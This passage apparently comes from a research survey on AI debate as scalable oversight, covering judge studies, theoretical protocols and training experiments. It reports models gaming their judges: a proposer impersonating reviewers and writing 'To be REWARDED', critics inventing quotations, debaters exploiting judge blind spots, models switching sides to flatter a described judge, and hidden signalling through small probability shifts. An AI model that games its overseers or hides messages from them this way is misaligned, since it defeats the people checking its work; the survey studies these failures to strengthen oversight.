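A judge can also state their view directly to the debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues studied such debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), mostly with people in all the roles. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories, as in Khan and colleagues' later work, and only the debaters could read the story.

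Before the debate and after every round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, wrote comments or questions, and decided whether to continue. The debaters saw all of it. The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to go on. This put a price on more information. A calibrated judge who is 80% sure expects a score of −0.72 before the penalty, and one who is 90% sure expects −0.47. Going from 80% to 90% is therefore worth about five extra rounds.

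The researchers did not penalize debaters for longer debates because they feared that a penalty would encourage a debater who expected to lose to give up early by arguing badly. Debaters could therefore see the judge's view after every round without a penalty, which fell on the judge instead.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Judges gained 0.09 bits of information about the answer per round of debate, more than the penalty of 0.05 per round, but gained 0.01 bits per round of consultancy. The average consultancy judge would have scored higher by assigning 50% to each answer at the start and stopping.

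Michael and colleagues had no condition in which the judge kept the probabilities secret, so the experiment can't show how much the debaters gained from seeing them. It does suggest when seeing them is useful. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%. The judge hadn't read the story and had no reason to favor either answer, so the debaters learned almost nothing from the first report and could find out which arguments had worked only from later ones.

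Some debates ended before the debaters could act on what they learned about the judge's view. In a quarter of the debates that ended with the wrong verdict, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so the honest debater learned of the change only when the debate was over. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round after the first round or after the judge changes sides, which would let debaters respond to the most important thing they had learned about the judge.

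A debater also has to be able to respond to feedback. When GPT-4 took the debaters' places, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so having an opponent made no measurable difference. GPT-4 received the same feedback as the human debaters, but 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges complained that they couldn't reliably get it to provide new quotations, even after telling it what they wanted to know.

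Khan and colleagues compared debates with and without comments from the judge, which both debaters could read. Human judges were exactly as accurate either way, and the comments made model judges less accurate. The researchers found this surprising, since judges can use questions to steer a debate toward what they are unsure about.

Their analysis of wrong verdicts by human judges offers an explanation. In 67% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly. In only 5%, it had ignored a concern the judge raised, though this figure includes debates in which the judge could not comment. The honest debaters mostly lost because they had missed the best evidence in the story, and knowing more about the judge wouldn't have helped them find it. Both debaters also learn from a public question, so the other debater's benefit may have offset any benefit to the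 honest one.

These judges also remained open to persuasion after the first round. Of 16 who answered a questionnaire, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. A debater that checked a judge's view after one round and took it as final would often have been wrong.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

The persuaders discussed so far knew from the start what they had to argue for. If a debater can choose its position, learning the judge's outlook may change the position as well as the arguments. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in debate and consultancy, using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed answer.

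The researchers first asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their own view on each of 300 questions. They repeated each question five times and rephrased it, then kept the 145 that each model answered consistently. Before a debate, they told the model that the judge was someone likely to disagree with it. For example, if a model put duty above retribution, they told it that the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. The model then chose which side to defend.

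All four models often chose the side the judge seemed to favor, but they rarely departed from their earlier view when they had no description of the judge. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). The two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, while Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, so having an opponent had no consistent effect.

Switching may have been a mistake, because in separate comparisons where each model argued both sides, all four were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing who held which view, it rated the arguments against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, who find lying effortful and tend to tell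 longer, more elaborate stories when they do it.

The judge's own opinions may explain the contradiction better. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never received the description and was told to be objective, yet it picked the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing. If it shared the debaters' views on most questions, as seems likely for a model with similar training, debaters who defended their own view were usually defending the judge's too. Their advantage would then come from the judge's leaning, which a comparison of single arguments wouldn't show.

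Either way, the debaters acted on false information about the judge. They can't be blamed, since they had no indication that the description was false, but they gave a lot of weight to an unverified claim about who was judging. A debater that changes its wording because of a wrong report may lose some persuasiveness, but the damage is harder to undo if it changes its answer.

If a proposer gets an accurate report of the judge's view before writing its own answer, it can gain by proposing what the judge believes, whether or not that is true. Checking the judge's view after committing to an answer avoids this problem, because the debater can then change only how it argues.

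A debater may still have good reason to ask the judge questions before answering. Michael and colleagues point out that a real user's question may be ambiguous, and that the right answer may depend on the user's situation and goals. They suggest letting debaters gather this information from the judge before committing to an answer. They warn, however, that a debater could use the conversation to talk the judge into a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests. The safest questions would be about what the judge means, not which answer the judge expects.

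### What training has covered

All these models worked from prompts, without training to persuade. Cheng and You trained a persuader, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, but it had no opponent. Its reward was the change in the listener's support on a scale from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support").

In three-round conversations, the average gain rose from 0.21 points before training to 0.38 after. With a single message, it barely changed, from −0.01 to 0.03. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, gained 1.27 points in three rounds and 0.23 in one.

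The larger gains over three rounds could mean that persuaders adapted to the listener's replies, or that they had more room for arguments. The larger models repeated themselves less as a conversation went on, which is some evidence of adaptation, since they were at least varying their approach. Separating the two explanations would require a version in which the persuader speaks three times without hearing any reply, and Cheng and You report no such comparison. They also describe a training prompt that gives the persuader the listener's initial belief, so the model did not need to ask for it.

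None of these studies trained debaters to decide whether to check the judge's view when checking has a downside. The persuaders in Moore and colleagues' game could choose to ask, but they had no opponent and no training, and a question used up only one of their eight messages. Michael and colleagues' debaters automatically saw the judge's probabilities every round. It is therefore unknown whether a debater trained to win would learn to check only when the benefit outweighs the downside.

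Such training could also fail because reinforcement learning can reward a well-timed question only if the model sometimes asks one. But o1-preview tended to disclose facts before it had asked enough questions, and a model that begins with this habit might go through many debates without being rewarded for asking first. An easy way to start would be to make the debater choose explicitly between asking and arguing on each turn, which worked for o1-preview without any training.

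## What a judge must do for honest debaters to win

A debater that predicts the judge's reactions well wins more often, but whether it also has to be right depends on how the judge decides. Theorists have found conditions under which the honest side can always win, and much of their later work deals with cases where one of those conditions fails.

### Settling a long computation with one check

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that if both debaters play as well as possible, a judge limited to quick checks can settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone. The judge works in polynomial time, which means its effort grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The questions are those in PSPACE, which a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory but perhaps an exponential amount of time.

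*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches a proof that works by repeatedly halving a computation. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of about a trillion steps (2^40) ends in "yes". She writes down the computer's memory contents halfway through. Bob says which half contains an error, and Alice writes down the memory contents at the middle of that half. After 40 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one half contains an error in every round, and Bob can keep choosing it. If she is right and writes down the true contents, Bob has no error to find.

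The judge also doesn't need to read much of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict. For example, a judge working alone would have to read all of a million-bit file to tell whether it contains an odd number of ones. In a debate, Alice records after each bit whether the count of ones so far is odd or even, and Bob points to a place where her record goes wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer (20 bits), the file's bit at that place, and Alice's entries before and after it, for a total of 23 bits.

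If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For any problem in PSPACE, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem, but that is closer to the minimum. By the formula above, 43 bits are enough for a circuit with a trillion gates. That is still very little for the judge to read, but Alice first has to write out a trillion values.

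The 2018 guarantee depends on several assumptions about the judge and the players:

- The judge never makes a mistake on the final check and applies the same rule to both sides.
- Both debaters can always find their best move. In the halving game, Bob has to know which half is wrong.
- One debater's gain is the other's loss. Otherwise they may do better by cooperating at the expense of accuracy.
- Debaters influence the judge only through their arguments. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a bribe or a threat could work even if the debater had no way of carrying it out, as long as the judge believed it.

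If the debaters don't play optimally, the stronger one may win while arguing the wrong side, and a losing debater may deliberately complicate the debate to make the outcome more random.

The theorem also describes players who already know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that training may never find a winning strategy even when one exists. They construct problems on which opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts, while cooperating debaters could learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

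### Why an honest judge may be a poor trainer

Instructing judges to say what they believe after hearing both sides, and rewarding debaters accordingly, causes problems both early and late in training.

In the earlier example, a judge who can add only two numbers needs the sum of a million, and the debaters should learn to state the sums of smaller and smaller parts of the list. Early in training, both debaters get most sums wrong, so the judge has no reason to believe a partial sum or an objection to one. Splitting the list then doesn't help a debater win, and it gives the opponent more to attack. Catching the opponent in a lie helps little too, because when both debaters are usually wrong, one's error is hardly evidence for the other's answer.

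Late in training, the proposer, the debater who answers first, is nearly always right, and the judge knows it. Suppose the proposer is right 99% of the time, and a critic can expose a false statement in 5% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. After seeing one exposed, an honest judge should still think the answer is 91% likely to be correct. The critic has found a real error, but its reward rises only from 0.01 to 0.09, and the proposer's reward barely falls. The proposer can then become careless with little penalty, at least until it is wrong often enough for the judge to give more weight to the errors critics expose.

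One reply is to have the judge follow a rule, such as the one Irving and colleagues give for debaters who change their answer. If Alice first answers Alaska, Bob argues for Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win even if Hawaii is the best of the three. This makes the verdict a worse guide to where to go on vacation but a better training reward, because a debater with a good first answer never needs to switch.

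Simple judging rules are easy to exploit. If the judge accepts every unrefuted statement as true, debaters gain by speaking last. If the first debater caught in a falsehood loses, debaters gain by saying nothing checkable, so one can state a total for the million numbers and refuse to break it into partial sums. A recursive rule works better. When N + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of N rounds. When no rounds remain, the judge makes a best guess. The judge can then give partial sums some weight, because the opponent had a chance to attack them. But the assumption is false early in training, and even later an unchallenged statement shows only that the opponent didn't expect to gain by attacking it.

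In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how they developed rules of this kind at OpenAI with people in all the roles. An honest debater and a dishonest one argued about tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour were unreliable, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of their case.

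The researchers then split the debate into rounds. Each round was about one disputed objection from the round before, and the last and narrowest round decided the whole debate. Dishonest debaters responded by claiming they had meant something else earlier. To stop this, Barnes and colleagues let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent from the moment it made a statement, without access to anything said later. A liar then has to work out every detail in advance or risk a contradiction. Models are easy to copy, but with people the researchers had to approximate this, for instance by using teams of two. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which is probably larger and includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

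Another reply is to hide from the judge which debater answered first, so that the judge's trust in first answers can't decide the debate. This fails if a debater finds a way to reveal the order. Assigning debaters sides on yes-or-no questions avoids the problem, but the best answer to many real questions is "it depends".

The right instruction for a judge may also change as debaters improve. Michael and colleagues, whose scoring rule rewarded honest reporting, departed from the 2018 instructions because their debaters were not optimal. They expect a norm of penalizing exposed lies to become more useful with stronger debaters.

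### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Penalizing exposed lies works only if the opponent can expose them. Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest debater could make up a very large argument with a small flaw in it. The honest debater might know there was a flaw, but if they couldn't find it, the argument counted as correct under the rules. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, after a more detailed account by Barnes and Christiano in 2020.

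Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each several hundred digits long. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. When Bob picks a range, she does the same with that range. Both of them can use a quick test to see that x is not prime, so they know at least one of her claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding the false claim would mean factoring x, for which there is no known fast method. Bob can only guess, and his chance of reaching a factor is practically zero.

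The judge can't let Bob win just for saying that there must be an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a correct argument. In this example the judge could run the quick test, but most questions have no such test.

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation. However, for a large piece of software this would mean documenting how and why every part works, and debate was attractive because it would avoid this work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that natural attempts to bring back the step-by-step breakdown run into obfuscated arguments again.

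### Betting on the subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob only estimates probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob states how likely he thinks the claim is to be true, and Alice receives a small reward that depends on how far this agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
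3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for how they combine. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new probability.

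Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the original claim gets no support. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing from the obfuscation.

Bob could also give low probabilities to true claims, and Alice would then need to show that he is wrong. If she knows the answers to all the subclaims, she can follow his errors down to the last round, where the human judgment goes against him. The stakes rise with each round, so her gain there outweighs her earlier losses.

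For this to work, Alice's argument must not depend too delicately on any one subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers correctly support it. If 66 papers support it, at least 17 of them, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 papers support it, one wrong paper is enough, so ρ is 50.

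Alice's argument may be correct but unstable, in which case Bob can defeat it by assigning low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. An honest Bob can still defeat unstable false arguments.

The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does, so he has to adapt whenever training changes her. The bound on Bob's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. An honest Alice's guaranteed average payoff, 1/ρ^(d+1) with d levels of subclaims, can be tiny. In principle a developer could check whether training has worked by seeing whether Alice reaches this payoff, but with ρ = 4 and five levels it is 1/4,096, and measuring it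 could take millions of debates. (The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.)

### Sampling the subclaims

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with random checks. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them, and Alice loses at once if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate moves on to it. A person judges the final subclaim.

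In the example with 66 supporting papers, Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 17 of them don't support it as she says, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking one of those, even if he doesn't know which they are. With d levels of subclaims, a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, this guaranteed chance is 1 in 1,024. About 3,070 repeated debates would catch a false answer with 95% probability, whereas the full tree would contain 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, final claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can succeed with substantially fewer than ρ^d human judgments if it can only ask the person questions.

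Sampling helps least when every subclaim is essential. If a proof needs 50 steps and fails if any one is wrong, ρ is 50, and random checks save nothing over reading the whole proof. Debates about mathematics therefore still depend on a critic who can find the bad step.

| Protocol | What an honest critic must do | Arguments covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with optimal players (2018) | Find the false subclaim, however hard that is | Any that break down into quick checks | Every question |
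| Doubly-efficient debate | Find a false step with realistic computing power | Those that a debater can write out in full | Every question |
| Prover-estimator debate | Give probabilities that the prover can't improve on | Stable, with few subclaims per step | Average over questions |
| Li and colleagues | Measure sensitivity and pick at random | Stable | Every question, with enough repetition |

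In the last two, an honest Alice must also know the answers to all her subclaims. Under Li and colleagues' guarantee, honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

### Judges with blind spots

All four protocols depend on the judge getting the final check right. Even random errors are a problem when the guaranteed chance of catching a liar is 1 in 1,024. If the judge gets 1% of final claims wrong, honest debaters lose about ten times as often as liars are guaranteed to be caught, so it could take many more debates to tell honest debaters from liars.

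Systematic errors are more dangerous because debaters can steer an argument toward the judge's blind spots, as Voudouris (2026) argued in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* A judge who is right about 99% of claims offers little protection if a dishonest debater can make the debate end on one of the rest. Researchers have seen trained debaters exploit their judges. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) explores a protocol that would tolerate a judge who is wrong about a small fraction ε of questions, even if nobody knows which ones. Wei Dai asked in a comment how to choose ε, and it is hard to see how to measure errors that nobody has noticed.

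A judge's errors during training can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that on some problems, debaters make only d mistakes under a perfect judge, but a number proportional to d × k if the judge gets k rounds wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown a label for the correct answer after each prediction, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus smaller terms.

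Voudouris suggests replacing the judge with a jury, but warns that this helps only if the jurors' errors are fairly independent. If seven jurors are each independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 71% of the time. On a question where a shared bias leaves each juror with a 40% chance of being right, the same vote is right only 29% of the time. A debater trained to win would look for questions on which the jurors share a bias like this.

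Carro and colleagues tested single judges and juries in a 2026 study that included 507 human judgments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as U.S. policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy among people judging alone rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, it did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

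Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so about half of the gain from debate only brought people up to chance. Still, their confidence helped predict whether they were right. When the researchers pooled these judges with others who had read the same kind of debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74% among those who reported at least 75% confidence. In the earlier experiment on cognitive biases, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

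Weaker models gained less from debate, and some lost accuracy:

| Judge (not given a belief) | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already had most of the facts, so the debates added little. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after.

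*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) also found that debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% among skeptics who started out wrong. Judges may do better if they check a critic's objections themselves. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends testing whether a judge verifies a critique or just takes the critic's word for it, and whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But looking things up is not enough on its own. In the experiments in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

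The jury results mostly fit Voudouris's warning. Weighting people's votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. With models as judges, going from three to seven made no significant difference, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven different models, but lowered it slightly in uniform panels of seven copies of one model. In the uniform panels, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different personality, so the benefit may not come from using different models. The debaters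 were not trained to look for biases that the judges shared, the case that worries Voudouris most.

### What else the debate tells the judge

A debater may be able to plant other beliefs in a judge who always reaches the right verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) start from the fact that a debater can often win in several ways and can choose among them to serve another purpose. For example, two accurate criticisms might each defeat a research proposal, but one of them also makes a rival laboratory look careless.

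They work this out for a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability in every round. The judge has to allow small errors, so Alice can shift each report slightly up or down to signal something unrelated to the question without affecting who wins. The information she conveys grows with the square of the shift and in proportion to the number of rounds, so if she halves the shift, she can convey the same amount in four times as many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for deviations that persist across several rounds. This limits the signal but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't cover other ways of slanting a debate, such as the choice between the two criticisms.

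## Whether training to win makes answers more accurate

The theorems about honest debaters describe players who already know how to win, but developers have to train their debaters to do so. The first two training experiments could measure only the judge's accuracy, because the researchers assigned the debaters their answers.

### Small gains for the judge

Anthropic (2023) published the first results from trained debaters. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story that the judge couldn't read, without seeing the other's argument. Each debater's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the judge's score for the other answer. Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, but judges were not noticeably more accurate when both debaters were stronger.

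Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when the researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers. A second judge, trained the same way but without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67% on new questions. The first judge therefore probably learned something about evaluating arguments, but this kind of training requires questions with known correct answers.

Arnesen and colleagues found that training a debater to win through self-play made the judge more accurate. Their debater, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before training and 67% after. Judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). After similar training, a consultant convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

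After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger forms of consultancy. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one arguing for each answer, which cancels out any tendency to believe whoever is speaking. Double consultancy puts both consultants' speeches into one transcript so that the judge can compare them, but neither consultant sees the other's speeches.

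| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, read separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Most of the 9-point gap between one consultant and a debate comes from hearing a case for each answer. Refutation could account for only the other 2 points, and these may instead come from a difference in training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had trained alone. In a further test, judges were just as accurate after one round of speeches, before either debater had heard the other, as after two.

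The debaters did appear to refute each other. In a debate about why a family is traveling, one debater argues that they are missionaries and quotes a character who looks forward to building a community and having many babies. The other argues that they want to make money and quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he made. In the second round, each accuses the other of misinterpreting its quotation, which gives the judge little basis for choosing between them.

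This fits poorly with the original argument for debate, which assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. But a model this small may be bad at refuting lies. When stronger models debated Teena's hike, a reply about the order of events settled the question.

### Debate training on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues also measured whether the proposer's own answers improved. They used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students. The model in training was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The proposer started slightly below this level and soon passed it. Except in the RLVR comparison, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

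Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when the proposer trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, 74.7% when it trained with debate, and 77.3% when it trained on an answer key (RLVR). Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and RLVR.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is the higher of the first two. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures combine three runs without a critic and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, while RLVR had a single run.

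The difference after the peak matters more than the 2-point gain. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

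The researchers could identify the baseline's peak only because they had an answer key. A developer without one would see the reward still rising, keep training, and end up with a worse model than the 72.6% suggests. Comparing the two peaks therefore favors the baseline. The choice of when to stop training matters much less with debate.

### What the proposer learned without a critic

One solution from late in the baseline's training shows how the proposer took advantage of the judge. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile in order during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible orders for the remaining typing.

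The proposer reasons that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. This assumes that letter 9 always comes next. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others.

The proposer then adds several imaginary reviews, in which a critic can't find any flaws and a judge finds the logic clean. Near the end it writes "To be REWARDED." The real judge accepts the answer, although its explanation has the secretary typing letter 9 last and the solution has letter 9 typed first.

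After 30% of training, the baseline's proposer impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions, and after 60% it did so in nearly all of them. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts, but it didn't develop the impersonation habit. In one debate, it had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It answered about 15.86, but the correct value is about 15.97. It had found a condition that the three solutions of a cubic equation must meet and assumed that meeting it was enough. The critic pointed out that the equation has only one real solution at the value the proposer had chosen, and the judge rejected the answer.

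Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways to make the judge's task easier without a critic, and neither helped. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall more steeply afterward.

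### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

To test whether more debate can make up for a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer quickly exploited this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal by the proposer slowed it further. With both, the proposer nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the standard judge and a critic. The rebuttal had made no difference with the standard judge, which was already performing well.

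The debates before the weak judge were unpleasant to read. Critics made up quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and proposers replied in capital letters with accusations of their own. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

In another experiment, the researchers told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it did so, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. By late in training it ignored the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to a normal proposer's.

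This recovery happened with or without a critic, so the reward accounts for much of it. As long as the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, a proposer that follows the instruction loses reward. Debate again kept the judge more reliable and reached a higher peak. The researchers call this a mild test, and a model that had learned dishonest behavior in earlier training might be harder to correct.

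The reward also overrode an instruction to be honest. The default prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving just like a critic told to present the strongest evidence against the solution.

A critic told to mislead made the weakened judge's verdicts less accurate, yet the proposer's answers improved about as much as before. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, similarly found that answers improved while the critic was exploiting the judge. This is possible because the proposer learns from differences in reward. A critic that attacks every solution lowers all the rewards, but the proposer can still learn if correct solutions lose less reward than wrong ones.

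### What the result depended on

The main result depended on strict limits on the length of the visible critique. In early experiments without these limits, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge tended to trust longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They settled on limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and left hidden reasoning unlimited. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

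Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, training leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. But a 150-word limit restricts long explanations of subtle errors as well as padding, and some of the errors that debate ought to catch may take more than 150 words to explain.

The critic may also limit how far debate can improve the proposer. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. It had to persuade the judge to accept right solutions as well as reject wrong ones, whereas a critic in ordinary debate training only attacks. The researchers suspect that convincing the judge of the truth is harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting blind spots. This could be partly why debate leveled off below RLVR, though they don't know the full explanation.

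Debate also makes training slower and the software more complicated, though these drawbacks end with training. They seem acceptable if debate prevents the baseline's decline, but large for a 2-point gain in accuracy.

Other debate rules can fail in training even if they have good theoretical guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied agents playing prover-estimator debate. The agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that even if a game rewards honesty at its equilibrium, gradient-based training may never reach that equilibrium.

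### Whether the critic has to be trained

Arcadia Alignment separately tested the effects of adding a critic and of making the critic better at winning. The group used best-of-N selection instead of training, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both players and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B as judge. The 28 questions covered programming, ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles and formal proofs that a computer can check. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved at most 60% of the time.

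Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, it raised the proposer's win rate but lowered the proposer's accuracy. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the formal proofs.

Some of these gains might come from using more computation. To check, Arcadia Alignment gave the proposer a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest full debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs.

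Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on average, though the effect varied between questions. One programming problem shows what a stronger critic could contribute. The task is to compute the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of M points each. The proposer's program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives the right answer, 20, for the problem's example but is wrong in general.

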